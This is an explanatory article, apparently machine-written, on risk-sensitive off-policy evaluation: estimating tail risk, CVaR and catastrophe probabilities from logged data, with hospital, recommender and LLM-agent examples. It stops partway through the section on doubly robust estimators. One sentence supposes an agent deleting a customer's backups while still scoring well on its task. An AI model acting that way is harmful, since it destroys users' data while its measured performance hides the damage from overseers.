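# Risk-sensitive off-policy evaluation: estimating tail outcomes and catastrophe probabilities from logged data

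## Judging a policy from another policy's records, and why the average is not enough

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using only records collected under a different rule. It developed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and people use it when trying the new rule would be costly or dangerous. Most work in the field estimates the new rule's average result. The risk-sensitive version instead estimates how bad the worst few per cent of results would be and how often the rule would lead to disaster.

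The classic case comes from hospitals. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, doctors had chosen doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A learning algorithm proposed different doses, and nobody wanted to test on live patients whether they were better. A streaming service deciding what to put at the top of a listener's home page faces a similar problem, with lower stakes. Firms check a candidate recommender against old logs before any live test, as Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) describe in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. AI developers have the same problem with agents that browse websites or run code. *Autoregressive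 Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that running every new agent live uses up budget and can have irreversible side effects.

Replaying an old recording with a new agent's choices swapped in fails because a different action changes the situations that follow. The rest of the recording may cover situations the new agent would never have reached. *The Replay Gap* (2026) explains this problem for agents that switch language models partway through a task. It found that when the switch came early, the new model's actions departed from the recording almost at once. Reweighting avoids the problem by leaving each recording intact and changing only how much it counts.

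### Reweighting, on one small example

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a simplified version of the sepsis problem, doctors make two decisions, four hours apart, each between fluids and a vasopressor. Suppose they choose the vasopressor a quarter of the time. Their policy is called the logging policy, β, because it was in use when the records were collected. The hospital is considering a target policy, π, which has never been run and would choose the vasopressor three quarters of the time.

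A trajectory is one complete recorded run: here, the patient's condition, the first choice, the condition four hours later, the second choice and the outcome. Its return is its total score, say 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so low values are bad. (A loss is a return with the sign reversed.)

The importance weight w of a trajectory is the probability of its actions under π divided by their probability under β. It is (0.75/0.25)² = 9 for a patient who received the vasopressor twice, 1/9 for a patient who received fluids twice, and 1 for a patient who received one of each. The patient's physiology also affects which trajectory occurs, but it works the same way under both policies and cancels out of the ratio. The method therefore requires only the action probabilities, not a model of the disease.

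To estimate the average return under π, multiply each recorded return G by its weight and take the mean. Two lines show why this works. Writing P for the probability of a whole trajectory τ,

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[wG] = \sum_\tau P_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\beta(\tau)}\,G(\tau)$$

$$= \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G].$$

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased because its average over all the logs that β might have produced equals the true value. The estimate from any single log can still be far from that value. Suppose a log contains 16 patients in exactly the proportions β implies: one who received the vasopressor twice, six who received one of each treatment, and nine who received fluids twice. The first patient survives, along with five of the six and six of the nine. The plain average return is 75, and the weighted estimate for π is about 92. If the patient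 who received the vasopressor twice had died, the weighted estimate would have been about 35.

### Effective sample size and coverage

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which for the 16 patients comes to 2.9. Longer trajectories make matters much worse. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, set out the reason: if the ratios at successive steps are independent and alike, the average squared weight is the one-step figure raised to the power of the number of steps. In the sepsis example the one-step figure is 7/3. With ten decisions instead of two, the hospital would need about 4,800 logged patients to match a single patient treated under π. Recorded agent runs are often longer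 than that, and *The Replay Gap* describes the effective sample size as collapsing over 50 steps.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real hospital data. Their test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. They use this simpler count as their effective sample size. Their policy always recommends a single action, so one mismatch with the doctors sets a patient's weight to zero. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight. The patients who kept a non-zero weight under the learned policy were also unusual, with recorded stays of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 in the data as a whole.

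Newer work reports larger effective sample sizes, but they can still be worryingly small. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested policies on about 2,750 held-out intensive-care stays and got effective sizes between 2 and 431, depending on the policy and the length of the time step. For one family of policies, the range was 26 to 50 with hourly decisions and 306 to 341 with decisions every eight hours. They calculated these figures after capping the largest weights and giving the doctors' estimated behaviour a one-tenth share in each policy.

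All of this assumes coverage, meaning that β sometimes takes every action that π might take. Without it, the sum in the derivation above leaves out trajectories that π would produce, and the omission does not show up in the calculation. Gottesman and colleagues ran into this problem when their algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, while the log held no untreated ones to compare them with. One of their estimators also ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the only records that kept any weight came from patients who had needed neither drug nor fluids and were healthier to begin with.

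A log can satisfy coverage and still contain too few relevant records for a usable estimate. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, the target policy picked among the ten best of 10,000 items. Logging items uniformly at random satisfies coverage, but only about one record in 1,000 then shows an item the target policy would choose, and that record gets a weight of 1,000. A log of 1,000 records has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no such item, which makes the estimated success rate zero. If it contains exactly one and that record is a success, the estimate is 100%. The simulated estimates clustered at those two values. A logging policy that concentrated on ten promising items did as well with 1,000 records as uniform logging did with 100,000.

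The evaluation also requires knowing β. A recommender can store the probability of each choice as it makes it. Doctors don't record these probabilities, so Sun and Tang had to estimate them from similar patients. Liu and colleagues treat the logging policy for language-model agents as unknown, since a log may mix several models, versions and prompts.

### Measures of the tail

Even an excellent estimate of the mean may be the wrong number to look at. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model workflow that answers correctly on most runs but occasionally makes a severe numerical error. These errors hardly change the average.

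The fullest description of what a policy might do is its cumulative distribution function, or CDF, written F(x): the probability that the return is at or below x. The other measures of risk come from it. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return that marks off the worst fraction α of outcomes, or more exactly the smallest x for which F(x) is at least α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within that worst fraction. When many outcomes sit exactly at the cutoff, only enough of them count to fill up the fraction. Bourigault and colleagues use an equivalent formula that takes care of this automatically:

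$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{VaR}_\alpha - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{VaR}_\alpha - G,\ 0)\big].$$

Some authors label the level by 1 − α, so that their "95% CVaR" is the 5% CVaR in this notation.

The catastrophe probability, p, is the probability that a trajectory under π ends in some specified disastrous event. It needs its own definition because the return may not reflect the event. An agent that deletes the customer's backups while finishing its task can still earn a high return.

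Policy A returns 94.9 or 104.9 with equal probability. Policy B returns 100 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 0 in the remaining run.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Variance | 25 | 9.99 |
| VaR at 5% | 94.9 | 100 |
| CVaR at 5% | 94.9 | 98 |
| VaR at 0.1% | 94.9 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.1% | 94.9 | 0 |
| Probability of losing everything | 0 | 0.001 |

The means are equal, and the variance is misleading because it makes B look like the steadier policy. VaR at 5% is even worse. B's worst 5% of runs includes the one-in-1,000 disaster, but the rest are ordinary runs, so the cutoff falls among them, at 100. It would stay at 100 even if the disaster caused a loss of a million instead of a hundred, because no event rarer than 5% can lower it.

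CVaR at 5% responds only weakly to the disaster. The worst 5% of B's runs contains 0.1% at zero and 4.9% at 100, which averages to 98, still comfortably above A. The tail is fifty times larger than the disaster inside it, which dilutes the loss. Here CVaR is just the mean on a different scale, because its shortfall from 100 is 2, twenty times the mean's shortfall of 0.1. Bourigault and colleagues prove a general version, in which CVaR moves exactly with the mean whenever the chance of anything below the best possible return is smaller than α. B's CVaR falls to zero only when α is as small as 0.1%. Choosing CVaR over the mean therefore helps little without a suitable α, and for catastrophes α has to be about as small as the probability of the catastrophe itself, where estimates are weakest.

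### From means to whole distributions

Doina Precup's work in 2000 brought importance weighting into reinforcement learning, and for the next two decades research on off-policy evaluation dealt overwhelmingly with the mean. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) turned to variance. This is harder than it looks, because weighting the returns corrects their mean but not their variance. If every patient in the two-decision hospital survives, every return is 100 and the true variance is zero. The weighted returns are 900, 100 and 11. Their mean under β is still the correct 100, but their variance is about 44,000.

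The remedy is to compute the desired function of the outcome first, then apply the weight once. The variance under π equals the mean of wG² minus the square of the mean of wG. Chandak and colleagues estimate the two factors of that square from separate halves of the log, which keeps the variance estimate unbiased, though it can be negative.

We can take the weighted mean of any function of the outcome, including one that equals 1 when the return is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The weighted mean of that function estimates F(x), and repeating the calculation for every x gives the whole CDF. Two groups developed this method independently in 2021. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) covers sequences of decisions, and *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covers single decisions. The second paper leaves VaR out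 of its guarantees because a tiny error in the CDF can change VaR a lot. For example, if policy B's disaster were very slightly rarer than one in 1,000, its VaR at 0.1% would jump from 0 to 100.

According to its inventors, the universal method now lets practitioners "fully characterize the (potentially dangerous or costly) behavior of a policy" without deploying it. They say it requires known action probabilities and a log in which everything π might do has a sufficient chance of appearing. The variance of its estimates grows exponentially with trajectory length.

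Those conditions are a serious constraint when estimating catastrophe probabilities. Suppose policy B is the target and the logging policy was more careful, taking the fatal action a tenth as often. A catastrophe then occurs on average once in 10,000 logged runs and has a weight of 10, while ordinary runs have weights close to 1. A log of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case the estimated probability is zero. If the log contains one, the estimate is 10/1,000, or 1%, which is ten times the true probability of 0.1%. The estimates average to the correct value over all possible logs, but no single log of this size can give an estimate between 0 and 1%.

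The 1% comes from one record weighted so heavily that it outweighs all the others combined. This problem gets worse when the losses themselves have heavy tails, meaning that enormous values are not rare enough to average away. The zero comes from a log that doesn't contain the catastrophe, so there is no record of it to reweight.

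## Reweighting logged outcomes to recover the whole distribution

Both bad estimates in that example, the zero and the 1%, come out of the same formula. Suppose a log holds n trajectories, and trajectory i has return $G_i$ and weight $w_i$. The estimated CDF under π is

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le x\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if not. On a graph, $\hat F$ is a staircase that climbs by $w_i/n$ at each recorded return, where an unweighted CDF would climb by 1/n every time.

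At any fixed x, the estimate is unbiased because it is a weighted mean like those in the previous section. Chandak and colleagues also prove that the largest gap between $\hat F$ and F over all x shrinks to zero as the log grows. Their proof allows for several logging policies, as long as each record includes the probability with which its own policy chose the actions. A firm could therefore pool logs from last year's recommender with logs from this year's.

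### Five records by hand

Here is a log of five trajectories, sorted from the worst return to the best.

| Return | Weight | Step (weight ÷ 5) | F̂ at that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.10 |

VaR at 20% is the return in the first row where the last column is at least 0.2. That is the second row, so VaR is 20. CVaR at 20% is the average return over the worst fifth of the probability, which consists of 0.10 at a return of 0 and 0.10 of the 0.40 at a return of 20, so CVaR is 10. Without the weights, each record would have a probability of 0.2, and both VaR and CVaR would be 0. The policy π looks safer than the raw log because the worst trajectory has a weight of only 0.5.

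The main text of the UnO ("universal off-policy estimator") paper gives a formula for CVaR that is right only for continuous distributions. It adds up everything at or below VaR and divides by α. On these five records it gives 40, which is impossible for an average of outcomes that are all 20 or less. The paper's appendix uses the formula from the previous section, which gives 10.

Estimates of VaR and CVaR are generally biased even though $\hat F$ is not, because neither quantity is a simple average. Estimated CVaR is too high on average, which is dangerous because it makes the tail look milder than it is. This happens because CVaR is the maximum over $v$ of $v - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(v-G,0)]$, and the maximum of a noisy curve tends to lie above the maximum of the true one. In the extreme case of a log with one unweighted record, the estimated CVaR is that record's return, so its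 expected value is the mean return.

### When the staircase does not end at 1

The staircase ends at the average weight in the log, so the last entry in the table is 1.10 even though no probability can exceed 1. The expected value of this average is 1, but in a single log it can be far from 1. The 16 hospital patients of the previous section came in exactly the expected proportions, so their weights averaged 1. If two patients had received the vasopressor twice, five had received one of each treatment and nine had received fluids twice, the staircase would end at 1.5. If no patients had received the vasopressor twice, seven had received one of each and nine had received fluids twice, it would end at 0.5, and the log would give no 75th percentile. A log of 16 has a 36% chance of containing no patient who received the vasopressor twice. When the staircase never reaches the required level, UnO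 defaults to the largest return in the log, which is very optimistic if that level is in the bad tail.

One repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the five-record log, dividing by 5.5 rather than 5 leaves VaR at 20 and moves CVaR from 10 to 10.9. The estimated cumulative distribution then always ends at 1, but it is biased. Chandak and colleagues show this with a log of one record, where dividing the weight by itself always gives 1, so the estimate describes β instead of π. The bias fades as the log grows, and the normalised estimate usually varies less from log to log. When Huang and colleagues turned two public classification datasets into logs of single decisions, the normalised version did at least as well as the plain one. In a small log, though, the bias pulls the estimate for π towards β, so π will look safer than it is if β was the more careful policy.

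The other repair, clipping, replaces every value above 1 with 1. In the table this changes only the last row, shrinking the step for the best return from 0.25 to 0.15. VaR and CVaR at 20% stay the same. Clipping can only lower the curve, so on average it understates the chance of doing as badly as x or worse. This rarely matters in the bad tail, where $\hat F$ is far below 1, unless a single record there has a weight larger than n. Clipping also doesn't repair a curve that ends at 0.5.

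### A band around the curve

An estimate is of little use without some idea of how wrong it could be, whether it comes from five records or five thousand. UnO provides a band that contains the whole true CDF with a chosen probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure, often 5%.

The construction starts from a handful of return levels called key points. For a key point κ, each record gives one value of w·1{G ≤ κ}, and the mean of this quantity under β is F(κ), so any valid confidence interval for a mean gives an interval for F(κ). Chandak and colleagues use one that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh designed in 2015 for data with a few enormous weights. They divide δ among the key points so that the chance that at least one interval fails is at most δ.

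A CDF never decreases, so the limits at the key points also bound the curve between them. If F(20) is between 0.01 and 0.08, then F is at least 0.01 everywhere to the right of 20 and at most 0.08 everywhere to the left. Extending each limit this way produces two staircases with the true curve between them.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and the CDF has intervals at two key points: 0.01 to 0.08 for F(20), and 0.05 to 0.20 for F(50). The upper staircase is at 0.08 up to a return of 20, at 0.20 from there to 50, and at 1 afterwards. This is itself a CDF, with 8% of runs at 0, 12% at 20 and 80% at 50. No distribution inside the band has more probability at low returns, so it gives the lowest possible mean, VaR and CVaR. Its CVaR at 10% is (8% × 0 + 2% × 20)/10% = 4. The lower staircase is the most favourable case, with 1% of runs at 20, 4% at 50 and 95% at 100, and its CVaR at 10% is 72.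 The log therefore supports a range of 4 to 72 for CVaR at 10%, 20 to 100 for VaR at 10%, and 42.4 to 97.2 for the mean.

Variance needs a different worst-case CDF because it is largest when probability is concentrated at both ends of the range of returns. This CDF follows the band's upper staircase at low returns, then stays flat until it meets the lower staircase, which it follows from there. The intervals for all the risk measures come from the same band, so they all hold whenever the band does, and another measure can be added without lowering the confidence level.

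The lower limit of 4 depends heavily on the assumption that no return can be worse than 0. If the worst possible return were −1,000, the same records and intervals would give a lower limit of −796 for CVaR, because the band allows 8% of runs to fall anywhere at or below 20 and the worst CDF puts them all at the worst possible return. The user of UnO must therefore state the worst possible return in advance, and for a catastrophe that number may be a guess.

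The number and positions of the key points also affect how tight the band is. Using too many gives each a tiny share of δ and therefore a wide interval, while using too few makes the staircases crude. Chandak and colleagues used about log n key points in their experiments. They searched 5% of the logged data for the positions that minimized the band's area, then built the band from the other 95%. A user who cares only about CVaR can instead search for positions that tighten the band in the lower tail, leaving it looser elsewhere.

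They also offer a much narrower interval based on the bootstrap, which redraws records from the log at random many times and measures how much the estimate varies. This interval has no guarantee for a finite log, and it is least reliable in the tail because redrawing from a log that contains no disasters can't produce one.

Chandak and colleagues tested UnO on three simulated problems. The first uses an open-source version of a diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The policy sets two parameters of a rule for insulin doses before meals, and each trajectory is one day for a virtual patient. In the second, a recommender chooses among items that interest the user to different degrees. In the third, an agent crosses a gridworld it can only partly observe, and the data come from two logging policies. The estimates of the CDF, mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR were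 accurate in all three. UnO's guaranteed bounds on the mean were competitive with those of an older method designed only for the mean. Its bounds on variance needed up to ten times less data than the dedicated variance method, because that method squares a weighted mean and so large weights affect it twice.

The bounds on variance and CVaR needed more data to tighten than those on the median. The CDF is usually steep near the median, so an error of 0.02 in its height barely changes the estimated median, but for a 2% tail the same error is as large as the tail itself. The lower bound on CVaR also depends on the upper bound on the CDF at low returns, and knowing that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 does not tighten that upper bound.

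These tests were also kinder than many real problems. The logging policies were mixtures of π and random choice, with π making up at least half, so the ratio at any single decision could never exceed 2. A hospital or an AI developer can't count on that. (UnO has extensions for a world that changes after the log ends, which a later section takes up.)

### One error figure for every measure of risk

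Huang and colleagues get their guarantee in a different way, in a method called Off-Policy Risk Assessment, or OPRA. They look for a single number ε that bounds the gap between $\hat F$ and F at every return at once. For single decisions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sup_x |\hat F(x) - F(x)| \;\le\; \frac{4\,w_{\max}\ln(4/\delta)}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

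Here $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, and $\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]$ is the mean squared weight. In the published version, Huang and colleagues state the bound for both the plain and the clipped estimator.

The next step is to bound the error in a risk measure using the error in the CDF. A risk measure is Lipschitz with constant L if changing the CDF by at most ε everywhere changes the measure by at most Lε. For returns between 0 and D, the constant is D for the mean, 3D² for the variance and D/α for CVaR. VaR has no such constant, because a small change in the CDF can make it jump. A band such as UnO's still gives an interval for VaR, but there is no general rule for how fast that interval shrinks.

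The factor D/α is the important one here, and it's easy to see where it comes from. For returns in [0, D], CVaR can be written as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^D \max\big(\alpha - F(x),\,0\big)\,dx.$$

If F is off by ε at every x, the integral is off by at most Dε, and dividing by α gives Dε/α.

Suppose a log has a million records, with a largest weight of 100 and a mean squared weight of 10, returns range from 0 to 1, and δ is 5%. The first term of the bound is 0.0018 and the second is 0.0187, so ε is about 0.02. Huang and colleagues also give a simpler bound that uses only the largest weight, but for this log it is 0.59, which is nearly useless. With the tighter bound, the mean is known to within 0.02, but CVaR at 5% is known only to within 0.41. At 1% the guarantee is ±2.05, which excludes no possible value. Reducing that to ±0.05 would take about 1.4 billion records.

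That is a poor return on a million records, and the estimate itself is much better than the guarantee suggests. The sampling error of CVaR comes from the average of w·max(VaR − G, 0), divided by α. Only records in the tail contribute to that average. If weights in the tail are typical of the log as a whole, the standard error is at most about

$$D\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]}{\alpha n}},$$

which is 0.03 at α = 1%. Even if every record in the tail had the largest weight, 100, it would be only 0.1.

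OPRA's figure is so much larger because it uses a single ε to bound the error across the whole distribution, including the middle, where errors are larger. Where F(x) is 0.01, the standard error of $\hat F(x)$ in this example is about 0.0003, but ε is 0.02. Dividing by α then multiplies the excess by a hundred.

### Whether CVaR error grows as 1/α or 1/√α

In the OPRA guarantee, the error grows as 1/α as the tail shrinks, while in the sampling formula it grows as 1/√α. These rates differ by a factor of ten at α = 1% and a hundred at α = 0.01%, so whether the slower rate is achievable matters a lot for catastrophes.

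There is a published theorem which implies that it isn't. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, extended OPRA to sequences of decisions and proved what statisticians call minimax lower bounds. A minimax lower bound shows that every possible estimator, however clever, has at least a certain average error in some environment. For the CDF, their bound is a constant times $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]/n}$. For CVaR they state

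$$\frac{cD}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]}{n}},$$

where c is a fixed constant (they write the level as 1 − α). If that were right, OPRA's 1/α would be unavoidable.

The stated bound can't be right for small α. Suppose π and β are the same policy, so every weight is 1, and the number of records stays fixed while α shrinks. The bound then grows without limit, but an estimator that ignores the data and always returns D/2 is never wrong by more than D/2.

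Results for ordinary, unweighted data point the same way. In 2007 Brown proved bounds on the error of CVaR for outcomes within a known range, which *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) restates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true tail is worse than the estimate by no more than

$$D\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}.$$

For a million unweighted records and α = 1%, this is about 0.045. Brown's bound on the opposite error, where the estimate is too pessimistic, has a factor of 1/α, but for safety the concern is an estimate that is too optimistic. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) credits Brown and a 2010 paper by Wang and Gao with showing that a factor of 1/√α is possible for bounded outcomes, and proves another such bound.

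The error in the 2022 proof seems to be in a step borrowed from Huang and colleagues' proof for the CDF. Both proofs use two environments that differ in the quantity being estimated but produce logs too similar to tell apart. In the CDF proof, the better outcome has probability 1/2 in one environment and 1/2 + d in the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions, is then at most about 4d². The CVaR proof keeps this bound but applies it to a tail event with probability α, where the divergence is roughly d²/(2α). This is far larger than 4d² when α is small, so a difference in the probability of a rare event is easier to detect than the proof assumes. For example, distinguishing 50% from 51% takes well over ten times as many records as distinguishing 1% from 2%.

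Using the correct divergence in the same argument gives a lower bound of order $D\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]/(\alpha n)}$, provided the log is large enough for the tail to contain a fair number of records. This matches the sampling error above. The 1/α in the published theorem therefore does not hold for bounded returns, but the rest of the theorem does, including the dependence on the mean squared weight. If poor overlap between π and β doubles the mean squared weight, a method that uses only the log needs twice as many records in the worst case. The lower bound for the CDF is also unaffected, since its proof uses the 4d² correctly.

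The factor 1/α can reappear when outcomes are unbounded. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves a lower bound with that factor for choosing the rule with the best CVaR, assuming only that the losses have a finite moment of some order slightly above 1. A tail of probability α can contribute at most αD² to the mean squared outcome when returns are bounded, but it can contribute nearly all of it when losses are unbounded, which removes the saving.

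For bounded returns, better guarantees than OPRA's are available. One option is to let the permitted error vary along the curve, as in the 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues, where the error at each x depends on the variance of $\hat F$ at that x. In the million-record example, a standard interval of this kind (Bernstein's inequality) is about ±0.001 at the point where F is 0.01. Dividing by α gives roughly ±0.1 for CVaR at 1%, before any allowance for covering the other points on the curve. This is three times the standard error, but it is a usable guarantee, which the single ε did not provide.

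More recently, Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, relaxed the conditions on the weights instead. They prove error bounds for the whole CDF that don't require the weights to have an upper bound. They also allow for situations in which β never takes the action π would choose. The log doesn't show what return that action would bring, so their estimator assumes the worst possible one. A policy that often chooses such actions therefore gets a poor score rather than an undefined one. But they still convert CDF error into CVaR error by multiplying by the Lipschitz constant, so their guarantee is just as loose for small α.

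None of the OPRA experiments tested estimates of rare, catastrophic outcomes. The 2021 paper tested CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, and the 2022 paper tested it over at least the worst quarter. The 2022 paper did use 200-step trajectories, where weights become extreme, and the estimators that did best there combined the log with a learned model (the subject of the next section).

### Estimating a catastrophe from the failures

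A catastrophe probability needs no curve at all. It is the weighted share of logged runs that ended in the catastrophe:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ ends in catastrophe}\}.$$

We can estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, or estimate the probability of a safe run and subtract it from 1. Both estimates are unbiased. They are identical with ordinary data but can be very different with importance weights.

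Suppose a million runs are logged, and one in ten happens to follow the choices π would make. Those runs have a weight of 10, and the rest have a weight of 0. The true catastrophe probability under π is 0.0001. About 100,000 runs then count, and about ten of them end in catastrophe. Counting the catastrophes gives an estimate with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{10 \times 0.0001}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.00003,$$

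about a third of the true value.

About 100,000 safe runs follow π, but the number varies by about 300 from one log to another. Each run has a weight of 10, so the estimated probability of safety varies by about 0.003, which is thirty times the catastrophe probability. One log might give 0.997 and the next 1.003. Subtracting these from 1 gives catastrophe probabilities of 0.003, or one run in 333, and −0.003, which is impossible. This noise comes from how many runs happened to follow π, not from catastrophes, and it enters the estimate because nearly all of those runs are safe. This method would need about 9,000 times as much data to be as accurate as the first.

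Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the discrepancy. The estimated probabilities of safety and catastrophe then add up to 1, and both methods give about ten catastrophes in 100,000 relevant runs.

The same choice arises along the whole CDF. When low returns are bad, $\hat F(x)$ in the lower tail already counts the bad runs, so it is the accurate version. When the log records costs or losses, the bad runs are at the top, and $\hat F$ there counts all the good ones. In that case it is better to estimate the probability of exceeding x directly. Huang and colleagues explain this in their 2022 paper and tested it on a problem called Cliffwalk, where an agent has to take a short path beside a costly cliff. For CVaR of the costs, counting exceedances did far better than using $\hat F$. A combined version, which picks whichever estimate has the lower measured variance at each point, was never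 worse than either. (One sentence in the paper recommends exceedances for the lower tail of rewards as well. That contradicts its own variance formula, and following it would reintroduce the problem.)

The difference is just as large for guarantees. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, study an operator who wants proof that no more than a small fraction u of requests will exceed a cost budget. For a single policy and a single budget, they use a standard upper limit on the failure probability:

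$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,w_{\max}\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the weighted failure indicators. If the million-run log above contains exactly ten catastrophes, this certifies with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.00027. The same inequality applied to the safe runs would typically certify only that it is below 0.008.

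Their main result is that this loss can become permanent, depending on what the operator stores. Suppose an operator comparing several policies keeps only the weighted indicators of success. These values show which action the system took when a request stays within budget, but they are zero for every policy when it goes over, so the action behind a failure can't be identified. With two actions, a log in which every failure came from the first can look identical to one in which every failure came from the second.

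Bourigault and Bourigault prove that certifying a safe policy takes more data when the log has been reduced this way. If the policy's failure rate is below the limit u by a fixed proportion, the amount of data needed grows as 1/u with the full log and as 1/u² with the reduced data, whatever method is used to process them. Simulations agreed closely, with fitted exponents of 2.00 for the reduced data and between 1.00 and 1.03 for methods that kept the failures or the action counts. When u is one in 10,000, certification takes about 10,000 times as much data with the reduced data as with the full log.

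The remedy takes little effort if the operator plans for it in advance. Alongside the success totals, the operator records the sum of the weights and the sum of the squared weights for each policy. Subtracting the success totals from these sums gives the failure totals, which make the full guarantee possible. On RouterBench, a benchmark for systems that choose which language model answers each request, adding those two numbers changed which system the operator could certify from the same log.

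## Using a learned model of outcomes

Reweighting uses only the weight and return of each logged run, and a run with zero weight contributes nothing. But a run that π would never have produced can still be informative, for example about what usually happens to a patient in shock who receives fluids. The direct method uses this information by fitting a model that predicts the distribution of returns for each situation and action, then averaging the predictions over the actions π would take.

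For single decisions, let $\bar F(x; s, a)$ be the model's predicted probability that the return is at or below x after action a in situation s. If the log contains situations $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the direct estimate of the CDF is

$$\hat F_{\text{DM}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\bar F(x; s_i, a).$$

This formula has no weights, so the estimate varies little from one log to the next. Its errors come from the model, and more data will not remove them if the model has the wrong form. Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that people often fit the model without regard to π, so it can be inaccurate for the actions π takes most often. The model can also come from a simulator or expert studies instead of the log.

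### From one decision to a sequence

For a sequence of decisions, the model can work backwards from the end. A Bellman equation expresses what will happen from one situation in terms of what will happen from the next. The familiar version deals with average returns. Sobel wrote one for the CDF in 1982, for fixed rewards, and Huang and colleagues extended it to random rewards in their 2022 paper:

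$$F_s(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[F_{S'}\!\left(\frac{x - R}{\gamma}\right)\right].$$

Here R is the immediate reward, S′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. For the total to be at most x, the discounted rewards from the remaining steps must add up to no more than x − R. Dividing by γ undoes the discount, so the total counted from S′ must be at most (x − R)/γ.

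Suppose an agent does two jobs, each by a careful method or a fast one. The careful method always earns 5. The fast method earns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The target policy picks each method half the time, and γ is 1. A single job then earns 0 with probability 0.05, 5 with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.45. The probability that the two jobs earn a total of 5 or less is the sum of the last column below.

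| First job earns | Probability | Second job may earn at most | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.0275 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 0.45 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.0525. Doing this for every x gives the whole CDF. With more jobs, the calculation repeats the same step from the last job back to the first.

Errors in the model compound in the tail. If the fitted model put the fast method's failure rate at 5% instead of 10%, its estimate of the chance of earning nothing at all would be half the true value for one job, a quarter for two jobs, and about a thousandth for ten. The estimated mean for ten jobs would be off by only 2.5 on a true value of 70.

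### Correcting the model with the log

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the model's errors on the logged actions:

$$\hat F_{\text{DR}}(x) = \hat F_{\text{DM}}(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big(\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le x\} - \bar F(x; s_i, a_i)\Big).$$

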